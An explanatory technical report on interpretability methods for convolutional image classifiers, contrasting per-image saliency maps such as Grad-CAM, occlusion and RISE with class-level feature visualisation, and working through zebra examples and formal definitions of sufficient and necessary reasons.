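# Instance-based and feature-based explanations of convolutional neural networks

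## Image classifiers and the two kinds of explanation

Instance-based and feature-based explanations are two ways of accounting for the output of a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that sorts images into categories. An instance-based explanation shows which parts of a single image affected the output. A feature-based explanation describes the visual properties that raise the network's score for a whole category, such as "zebra", across images.

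Convolutional networks became the usual tool for recognising objects in photographs after 2012, when one of them cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, to 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) reported these figures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They also wrote that nobody had much insight into how the networks worked, so improving them was a matter of trial and error. Explanation methods for image classifiers developed in response to this problem.

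### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across these numbers. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum.

Take a filter of three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and +1, a bias of zero, and a single colour. Over an evenly grey patch the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over the edge of a zebra's stripe, with black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over the opposite edge, white to black, it is −3. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative sum with zero, which leaves a filter that responds to edges in one direction only. Many layers end with max-pooling, which keeps the largest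 value in each small neighbourhood, so that the presence of an edge survives and its exact position does not. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers, put the three steps into one line:

$$A^{\ell} = \text{maxpool}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(A^{\ell-1} * K^{\ell} + b^{\ell}\right)\right)$$

Here $A^{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output (for the first layer, the image itself), $K^{\ell}$ are the filters of layer $\ell$, $b^{\ell}$ are their biases, and the asterisk denotes the sliding multiplication.

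Each number a filter outputs is an activation. One filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, and the filters of the next layer take all the channels of the layer below as input, so later layers can respond to combinations of what earlier layers detected. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes the usual progression from edges and corners in the first layer, through components such as a door or a leaf in the middle, to entire buildings or trees near the end. This progression emerges in training, without being programmed, as an algorithm adjusts the weights over a very large number of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels.

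Fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers, and each of their neurons receives every activation from the layer below. For example, the network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) examined in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* has five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. Its last fully connected layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images.

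Each of the 1,000 outputs is a class score, also called a logit. The scores can be any size, and a final formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Explaining a class's score is different from explaining its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and a picture scores 8 for zebra, 6 for horse and 3 for tiger. The probability of zebra is then 88%. If a change to the picture lowers only the horse score, to 4, the probability of zebra rises to 98% even though the zebra score is the same. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues worked with the raw score.

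In this literature, "unit" can mean either a single channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of a fully connected layer, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't trust your eyes*. A class score is the output of one neuron in the last layer, so any method that explains units can, in principle, explain classes too.

Most explanation methods also need the gradient. The gradient of the zebra score lists, for each number in the image, the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in one pass from the output back to the input. Training uses the same algorithm to compute gradients with respect to the weights, which are then adjusted. To explain a trained network, researchers keep the weights fixed and examine the gradient with respect to the pixels.

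### Two questions about a zebra

Suppose that a photograph of a zebra at a waterhole goes in and "zebra" comes out with the highest score. A person might ask, "Why this output for this image?" Or the person might ask, "What does the network look for in this class?" ("Look for" is the field's shorthand. A network has no aims, and the phrase means only that some visual property raises the score.)

The classification of a single image is usually explained with a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each region of the photograph affected the zebra score. The value the method gives to a region is called its attribution. For the waterhole photograph, the map might be bright along the striped neck and dark over the water. The map applies only to that photograph, so a photograph of a zebra half hidden in tall grass needs its own map, which may be bright somewhere else.

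Activation maximisation is a common way to study what a network associates with a whole class, such as zebras, without using a photograph. Researchers start from noise or a blank image and change the pixels step by step until the zebra score is high. They then inspect the resulting picture to see what has appeared in it, such as stripes, a mane or a patch of savannah.

A class can also be explained using many real photographs. *Best of both worlds* (2021) measured how far a classifier relied on each of several named concepts across a set of zebra images. The classifier relied mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes. Grassy fields and grassy savannah also counted towards "zebra", as did four legs, slightly. More colourful images seemed to lower the chance of the label. The shape of a horse was important for some images but did not count towards "zebra" overall.

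That last finding shows how the two questions differ. For one of the images in which horse shape mattered, a saliency map could correctly highlight the outline of the body, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the class as a whole depends on the outline. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Grassland raises the zebra score on average, but this does not establish that it did so for the waterhole image, which may contain no grass. Ras and colleagues see the same limit in activation maximisation, which they say gives insight into what a network has learned but does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

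This gap affects people who use saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used algorithm. The maps helped participants notice some image features to which the network was sensitive. They seemed to give very little help in predicting the network's output for new images, which is closer to a question about the class.

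A class-level feature may not be required for the class. If stripes raise the zebra score across many zebra images, they are a class-level feature, but the network might still label a picture without stripes "zebra" because of the animal's mane and the grass. Stripes would be a required feature only if removing them changed the label of every image that the network classifies as "zebra".

### Where the distinction comes from

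Activation maximisation is the older of the two techniques. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced it in 2009 for networks trained without labels. The neurons in such networks are not labelled with classes, and according to Simonyan and colleagues, a later team needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron that responded to a given class.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first explanation methods for convolutional networks to 2013, with Zeiler and Fergus first and Simonyan and colleagues one month later. Zeiler and Fergus had two techniques. They covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed, and they projected the activations of inner channels back to pixels to show what had activated them. Simonyan and colleagues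 class the projection as image-specific because it starts from the activations that one particular image caused, even though it seems to show what a channel detects in general.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" presents both kinds of explanation. Its network was trained on labels, so each neuron in the last layer stood for a known class, and both explanations use the score of the neuron for the chosen class. One is a synthesised image that depicts the class and is "not specific to any particular image". The other is a saliency map for a given photograph and class. Both rely on the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map shows the size of this gradient at a real photograph. The synthesised image is made by repeatedly changing a picture according to the gradient and recomputing the gradient for the changed picture. The two kinds of explanation therefore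 differ in whether the result is tied to a supplied image, more than in the underlying mathematics.

Later writers have kept the distinction between the two kinds of explanation but renamed them. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes two threads of research: feature visualisation, which generates examples to show what a network or part of it responds to, and attribution, which studies which part of an example is responsible for the network's response. Geirhos and colleagues write that saliency methods attempt to explain the response to an individual sample, while feature visualisations attempt to explain a unit's general sensitivity. In *Prototype Generation* (2023), Tagade and Rumbelow call these "local" and "global" explanations. They add that because feature visualisation does not depend on data, it could reveal failures that the test set contains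 no examples of.

The two papers agree on this even though they are on opposite sides of a dispute. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that synthesised images reveal how a network processes natural ones, and Tagade and Rumbelow were responding to an earlier version of that criticism. However, "global" is a broader claim than "general sensitivity of a unit". A synthesised zebra concerns only one score out of a thousand, so calling it a global account of the model overstates its scope. Work on the technique continues. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still describe feature visualisation as a way to decode what information neurons respond to, but they acknowledge that current methods often produce unrecognisable pictures.

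### Terms that clash

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "feature". It can mean an input feature, which for an image is a pixel value, or an internal feature, which is an activation inside the network. In ordinary speech, it means a visible property such as stripes. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) carefully distinguish pixels from activations in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, but many writers don't specify which meaning they intend.

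In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) use "feature-based explanation" to mean one that gives an importance score to each feature of the input, commonly as a saliency map. This is the reverse of the usage in this report. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use the phrase as Vadillo and colleagues do. Tamboli (2021), in *Explaining model's visual explanations from its decision*, uses it for pictures of filters and activations and puts saliency in a separate category. "Feature visualisation" also has several meanings. Grün and colleagues use it for occlusion, saliency maps and synthesis, and a note in *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that attribution has also been called feature visualisation.

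The terms "example" and "instance" are also confusing. For Vadillo and colleagues, an example-based explanation justifies a classification by the input's similarity to prototypical inputs of the predicted class, such as classifying an image as a zebra because it resembles prototypical zebra images. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) uses "instance-based evidence" for much the same thing. Its prototypes derive from real training data, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow's are synthetic.

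The term "global" also has no settled meaning. Kim and colleagues call an explanation global if it holds for most inputs in a class. Hada and colleagues reserve the term for a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network on any input, and they put activation maximisation in a separate category. Tagade and Rumbelow count feature visualisation as global but Network Dissection as local, which is odd because Network Dissection labels units by their behaviour over a whole annotated dataset.

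This report classifies explanations by the inputs they apply to. An instance-based explanation is computed for a single input and valid for that input, so a saliency map is instance-based, even if surveys call it something else. A feature-based explanation describes what a unit or class responds to across inputs, usually through a synthesised image. A "prototype" is an image synthesised for a class and meant to produce internal activations close to those of natural images of that class.

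Some methods average instance-based explanations to explain a whole class. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) computes how much the concept "striped" contributed to the zebra score in one picture, and then averages that value over, for example, 200 pictures of zebras. This requires collecting all 200 pictures.

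## How a saliency map explains one image

Making a saliency map requires a trained network, one photograph and a target class. The target is usually the class with the highest score, but it can be any class, so the waterhole photograph also has a map for "horse". Some methods compute the attributions from the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, some combine activations and gradients from a late layer, and others hide parts of the photograph and record the change in the output.

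### The gradient at the pixels

Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier far simpler than a network. Its class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, and $w_c$ holds one weight for each of them. If a weight is large, whether positive or negative, a small change to that pixel value moves the score a lot, so the sizes of the weights rank the pixels by importance. A convolutional network does not compute a weighted sum of its pixels, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

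$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights are now the gradient at $I_0$. The photograph goes forward through the network once, and backpropagation returns the gradient in one backward pass. Each pixel has three gradient entries, one per colour, and the map keeps the largest of them in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

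If the entries for a pixel on the zebra's neck are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, that pixel gets 0.9. The result is a grid with the same height and width as the photograph. Its values have no sign, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects for an object-locating competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method was trained with location labels. They had to extend the highlighted area in each map outwards to pixels of similar colour, because the gradient might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

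The gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. A common variant, "gradient times input", multiplies each gradient entry by the input value at that position, so an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero.

### Grad-CAM

Gradients at the pixels give detailed maps, but the maps for two different classes can look almost the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) raised this objection in *Grad-CAM* and moved the calculation to the last convolutional layer, the deepest layer whose activations still correspond to positions in the image.

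The first step is to find out how much each channel matters for the class. Backpropagation runs from the class score $S_c$ down to that layer, which yields a gradient for every position $(i,j)$ of every channel $A^k$. Averaging over the $Z$ positions gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

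$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one channel has an activation of 3 at the zebra's neck and a weight of 0.5, while another has an activation of 2 over the water and a weight of −0.4. If no other channel is active, the neck gets 1.5 and the water gets −0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to 0 because those regions probably belong to other classes. They also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradient to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

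In VGG-16, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer is 14 by 14, so each cell of the map stands for a block of about 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. The procedure takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

### Hiding parts of the image

Masking needs only the network's output, not its gradients or activations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

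*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out the procedure as an algorithm, which amounts to a sum over $n$ masks:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\left(1 - \frac{f(I \odot M_i)}{f(I)}\right)$$

Each mask $M_i$ is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the network's output for the class. If hiding the neck lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2, every hidden pixel gains 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 in $H$. Dividing $H$ by the sum of its values gives the finished map. The network runs once on the intact photograph and once for each mask.

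A single square cannot reveal that two distant regions matter together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random combinations of regions instead. They drew a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarged it to the size of the image with soft edges, shifted it by a random amount and repeated this $N$ times. The attribution of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

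where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts this more simply: apart from the soft edges, the value is the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

| Method | Access it needs | Network passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient at the pixels | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
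| Sliding square (64 pixels wide, steps of 8, image 224 pixels wide) | Output only | 442 forward (21 × 21 positions, plus the intact image) |
| RISE | Output only | 4,000 forward for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 |

Masking is less wasteful than it appears in the table when someone wants maps for several classes, because each masked copy gives an output for every class. The gradient methods need a new backward pass for each class.

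The extra passes do not always produce a better map. Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in each map's order of importance and measured the area under the falling probability curve, where a smaller area means a better ranking. On ResNet-50, another common network, RISE scored 0.108, Grad-CAM 0.123 and the sliding square 0.142. The sliding square did worse than Grad-CAM even though it takes hundreds of passes through the network.

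A mask can change a classifier's output through its shape as well as through what it hides. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon".

The methods can disagree about a single photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient, with occlusion maps on 2,510 images, using the occlusion maps as the reference. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the regions identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, which may be right, but a correlation of 0.254 is still weak agreement between two explanations of the same output.

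### Why the map belongs to one image

The linear classifier uses the same weights for every photograph, so its gradient map for a class is the same for every image and describes the class. In a network with ReLU units, the map can differ between images, because the photograph determines which sums are positive and pass through the units.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) includes a short proof that the signs of the internal activations completely determine the gradient. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear classifier with fixed weights, but a switch can change those weights. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the input space as divided into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function. Max-pooling adds similar switches, because the gradient passes only through the position with the largest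 value.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived how far an input can move in any direction with a guarantee that its gradient stays the same:

$$\epsilon(I) = \min_{j} \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_I z_j \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_j$ is the sum that unit $j$ computes before ReLU, and the denominator is the length of that sum's gradient. Take a unit that adds two pixel values and subtracts 1. At pixel values of 1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5, the gradient is (1, 1) with length 1.41, and the nearest switching point is 0.35 away. Beyond that point, the unit outputs zero and its gradient is (0, 0). In a network with many thousands of units, the region where the gradient stays constant ends at the nearest switching point of any unit. Lee and colleagues consider the gradients of deep networks generally unstable, and they proposed a training method to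 enlarge these regions.

In some networks, including ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's channel weights $\alpha_k^c$ are the same for every photograph. These networks average each channel of the last convolutional layer over the whole image and compute the class scores as weighted sums of those averages, so the $\alpha_k^c$ are, up to a constant, the weights in those sums. The Grad-CAM map is still specific to one photograph because the activations $A^k$ are. A masking map is also specific to one photograph, since it is computed from masked copies of that photograph.

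A classifier with only three features makes the dependence on the image easy to check by hand. Let $a$ stand for stripes, $b$ for a mane and $c$ for grass, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

$$s = a(b + c)$$

and the classifier assigns the class "zebra" when $s$ is at least 1. The gradient has the entries $b + c$ for stripes, $a$ for the mane and $a$ for grass.

| Image $(a, b, c)$ | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
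|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Stripes and grass (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| All three (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |

The classifier labels all three images as zebras, but gradient times input explains each one differently. The mane receives attribution in the first image, none in the second, and half as much as the stripes in the third. Each explanation is correct for its own image, but no single row shows which feature the classifier requires to label an image as a zebra.

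The plain gradient gives grass a value of 1 in the first image, where there is no grass, because adding some would raise the score. Masking gives the same values as gradient times input in this example. If all three features are present, removing the stripes lowers the score from 2 to 0 and removing the mane lowers it from 2 to 1. RISE would give the missing grass in the first image 0.25, which is the average score over all the masks, so zero is not the neutral value on a RISE map. Attributions are not necessarily shares of the score, since those in the last row add up to 4 and the score is 2.

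### Where, but not what

A saliency map of a photograph scores regions of the image, whereas the three-feature classifier has features named in advance. Suppose the stripes and the mane in the third image are both on the animal's neck. The map would give the neck 2 + 1 = 3 and the grass 1, and a reader could not tell from the 3 how much came from the stripes.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show the same problem with a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The map for the correct class is brightest on the head, especially at the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the colour of these parts mattered, their shape, or both. Maps for other birds help little, because they almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

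The method of Achtibat and colleagues restricts the backward pass to one internal channel at a time, then finds other images in which that channel was most relevant to the output. For the Northern Flicker image, the most relevant channels were ones that respond to dots, and they were active on the bird's body. Achtibat and colleagues could name this property only after looking at the other images. *Visual-TCAV* also adds a named concept to the location. In one of its examples, the network classifies an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounts for more than half of the dalmatian score. A saliency map could have marked the ox's coat without showing that the spots were the problem.

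Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a Grad-CAM map can locate the cat in a picture without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Another of their experiments shows how much people add when they interpret a map. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. They also had evidence beyond the maps, since the network was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses, and the training images of doctors were 78% men and those of nurses 93% women. When they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Their diagnosis was probably correct, but the network could equally have highlighted a face because it was using age or a surgical cap.

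### Two classes, one photograph

Every method described so far takes a class as an input, so its maps should change when the class does. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with photographs that contained objects of exactly two categories. They showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which category each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with maps that combined Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and 44% of the time with maps from guided backpropagation alone.

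In that test the two categories were different objects, which usually occupy different places. Separating two candidate labels for the same object is harder. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this using the network's first and second choices for each image. They made a map for each choice and calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images at random and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

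Williamson and colleagues compared five established methods, Grad-CAM and four related ones, on four networks trained on ImageNet. A method passed on a network if its p-value was below 0.05, and 10 of the 20 combinations failed. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, with a p-value of 1 on both, and on ConvNeXt, with a p-value of 0.87. A p-value of 1 suggests that the overlap was well above half. Only ScoreCAM passed on ResNet-50. All five methods passed on DenseNet-201, but four failed when the researchers took the activations from a slightly later layer.

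The paper's abstract describes the maps for different classes as "nearly identical". That claim is stronger than the test can support, because methods with median overlaps of 55% and 95% would both fail. But the threshold is generous, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of their pixels. Common methods therefore often highlight much the same region for both labels. One reason may be that the Grad-CAM formula uses the same activations $A^k$ for every class and changes only the channel weights.

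However, the maps for two labels can overlap without either being wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, the top two labels for a picture of a bird are "water ouzel" and "oystercatcher". The evidence for both may well lie on the bird's body, in different properties of the same pixels. Both maps would then be correct, but they wouldn't explain why one label ranked above the other.

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes what the class has in common with its rivals. It uses a validation set to find the $k$ classes that the network most often confuses with the target class. It then averages the gradients of their scores at the chosen layer, $\bar{\gamma}$, and subtracts from the target's gradient, $\gamma_u$, the part that points in the same direction:

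$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{\gamma} \rVert^2}\,\bar{\gamma}$$

The rest of the calculation resembles Grad-CAM, with an extra backward pass for each rival class. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but it did not reliably find more influential pixels than the older methods. Removing the pixels that CASE highlighted most strongly lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 0.141, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG-19, two of the older methods produced significantly larger drops than CASE.

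The overlap test is stricter in this respect than the "sanity checks" that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency maps hardly changed. If a method passes this check, its maps depend on the trained weights, but they may still be the same for every class.

In *DiffCAM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a different comparison. They objected that Grad-CAM weights channels by how quickly they would change the score, even for an atypical image. They give the example of a student who fails a language test. Writing scores separate passes from failures better than reading scores do, so a gradient explanation attributes the failure to writing. But this student writes as well as the average student who passed and reads much worse, so reading is the better explanation.

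DiffCAM therefore compares the image with a reference group of other images. It averages each channel over the positions in the image to get a list of numbers, $z$, and does the same for every reference image. The channel weights are

$$w^{*} = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat{\mu})$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the reference lists and $S_v$ measures how much they vary around it. Suppose that an image exceeds the reference average by 2 in each of two channels, which vary independently. If the variation is 4 in the first channel and 1 in the second, the weights are 0.5 and 2. A difference counts for more in a channel where the reference images are alike. The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, as in Grad-CAM.

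The choice of reference group determines what the map explains. Comparing a zebra image with all the other classes shows why the network classified it as a zebra, while comparing it only with horses shows why it wasn't classified as a horse. Li and colleagues also compared badly written zeros with ordinary ones, and the maps highlighted the breaks and stray curves that may have led the network to classify them as other digits, mostly sixes. On chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, DiffCAM matched the areas marked by annotators somewhat better than Grad-CAM did, scoring 0.492 to 0.467 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet objects with ResNet-50, their overlap scores were nearly equal, at 0.534 for DiffCAM and 0.528 for Grad-CAM.

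Unlike Grad-CAM, DiffCAM calculates its weights without the class score, so it can work on networks that have no classes. However, its map shows how an image differs from the reference group, and a difference in activations may have little effect on the score. The map applies only to the image being compared, even if the reference group contains thousands of images.

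## Why one image cannot show what a class requires

A requirement applies to every image that the network assigns to the class, but a saliency map covers only one of them. Even a map that is completely correct about that image therefore cannot show what the class requires.

Written out, the claim that a class $c$ requires a feature $i$ is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } f(x) = c: \quad f(x \text{ without } i) \neq c$$

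where $f(x)$ is the label that the network gives to image $x$. A single image provides a single $x$. If the label survives the removal of $i$, the claim is false, and no other image can rescue it. If the label changes, the claim has passed one test and faces another for each remaining image of the class. One image can therefore refute a supposed requirement but cannot establish it.

### Two classifiers with the same map

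For example, the three-feature classifier computes the score $s = a(b + c)$ from stripes, mane and grass. Only three of the eight possible inputs reach the threshold of 1 and get the label "zebra".

| Image $(a, b, c)$ | Without stripes | Without mane | Without grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane (1, 1, 0) | Class lost | Class lost | Has no grass |
| Stripes and grass (1, 0, 1) | Class lost | Has no mane | Class lost |
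| All three (1, 1, 1) | Class lost | Class kept | Class kept |

Someone who tested only the first image would conclude that the class requires both stripes and a mane. The second image shows that a mane is not required, because it has none and is still labelled "zebra". The third image keeps its label when its mane is removed, but this is the same evidence, because removing the mane produces the second image. Stripes pass all three tests, and the classifier labels nothing else "zebra", so the class requires stripes.

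A more accurate map of the first image would not have prevented the mistake. Consider a second classifier, with the score

$$s' = ab(1 + c)$$

and the same threshold of 1. For the image with stripes and a mane, both classifiers give a score of 1. Both have the gradient (1, 1, 1) there, and gradient times input is (1, 1, 0) for both. Masking cannot separate them either. A mask that sets features to zero never adds grass, and without grass both scores reduce to $ab$. However, the second classifier never labels an image "zebra" unless it has a mane. Its class requires a mane and the first classifier's class does not, although the gradient and masking maps of this image are identical.

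Tan, Khan and Guan (2020) raise a related worry in *Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Neurons in the later layers can respond to mixtures of patterns, so an attribution tied to one dataset example may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For the first classifier, the missing part is the route through stripes and grass.

One map can show what a class requires if a person already knows something about the classifier as a whole. Suppose the score is $2a + b + c$ and the threshold is 3. This linear classifier gives all eight inputs the same labels as the first classifier, and its gradient is (2, 1, 1) everywhere. Without stripes its score cannot exceed 2, so a person who knows the threshold and knows that the classifier is linear can work out from one map that the class requires stripes. This inference depends mainly on knowing that the weights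 never change. In a convolutional network, the weights are constant only in a region around each photograph.

### Sufficient, contrastive and necessary

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give exact definitions of explanations for one input and for all inputs. They use classifiers with two possible outputs and $n$ features, each equal to 0 or 1. A set of features $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the input $x$ if

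$$\forall z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)$$

The expression in brackets is an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. With the features in $S$ fixed, nothing that happens to the rest can change the label. A global sufficient reason is a set that has this property for every input:

$$\forall x, z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)$$

The set $S$ is the same for every input, but each input keeps its own values for the features in $S$.

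A contrastive reason is a set of features whose alteration can change the label:

$$\exists z: \quad f(x_{\bar{S}}; z_S) \neq f(x)$$

A feature is locally necessary for $x$ if it belongs to every sufficient reason for $x$. Bassan and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the feature is a contrastive reason by itself, so if features are 0 or 1, we can test for it by flipping the feature and checking whether the classifier's output changes. A feature is globally necessary if it is locally necessary for every input.

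The next table applies these definitions to the first classifier. It lists only minimal sufficient reasons, meaning those that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were dropped.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | Label | Minimal sufficient reasons | Locally necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Zebra | {stripes, mane} | Stripes, mane |
| (1, 0, 1) | Zebra | {stripes, grass} | Stripes, grass |
| (1, 1, 1) | Zebra | {stripes, mane}; {stripes, grass} | Stripes |
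| (1, 0, 0) | Not zebra | {mane, grass} | Mane, grass |
| (0, 0, 0) | Not zebra | {stripes}; {mane, grass} | None |
| (0, 1, 0) | Not zebra | {stripes} | Stripes |
| (0, 0, 1) | Not zebra | {stripes} | Stripes |
| (0, 1, 1) | Not zebra | {stripes} | Stripes |

An input is often classified as "not zebra" because it lacks certain features. The input (0, 1, 1) keeps this label as long as stripes are absent.

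The image with all three features has two minimal sufficient reasons, and both are correct. In larger classifiers, there can be many more. Bassan and colleagues use a classifier that outputs 1 whenever at least half of its features are 1. If every feature of the input is 1, any half of them is a minimal sufficient reason. With 10 features there are 252 such halves, and with 20 there are 184,756. An explanation that presents one of these sets is accurate, but it is not a list of features the output requires.

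Stripes are not globally necessary in this framework, because adding them at (0, 0, 0) or removing them at (1, 0, 0) leaves the label at "not zebra". The other two features are not globally necessary either. Bassan and colleagues require a feature to be necessary for all inputs, including those outside the class, but what "zebra" requires depends only on the inputs labelled "zebra". A required feature is one that passes their test on all of those inputs.

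A second restriction applies because their test counts any change to a feature, while a requirement concerns only its removal. If a classifier assigned a class whenever grass was absent, grass would be globally necessary, since changing it would always change the label, even though the class requires the absence of grass.

The absolute sufficient reason, an older notion that Bassan and colleagues discuss, comes closer to the class-level question. It is a set of feature values that guarantees a given class whatever the other values are. "Zebra" has two minimal ones, stripes with a mane and stripes with grass. Stripes appear in both, which again shows that the class requires them. *Why this and not that?* (2025) describes two senses of "global" that match the difference between absolute and global sufficient reasons. An explanation is global in a conditional sense when it explains whichever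 inputs satisfy it, as "if there are stripes and a mane, then zebra" does. It is global in a categorical sense when it explains the whole classifier, as a global sufficient reason does.

### Combining the reasons from every input

Local reasons can be combined into global ones. Bassan and colleagues proved that a smallest global sufficient reason is a minimum hitting set, meaning a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from every local contrastive reason across all inputs.

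If a set $S$ shared no features with some contrastive reason, we could hold $S$ fixed and change the label by altering the features in that contrastive reason, so $S$ would not be sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ is not sufficient for some input, then changing some features outside $S$ alters the label, and those features form a contrastive reason that shares no features with $S$.

In the paper's example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature is in all three. The answer is {2, 4}, which shares at least one feature with each reason, because 2 is in the first two and 4 is in the last two.

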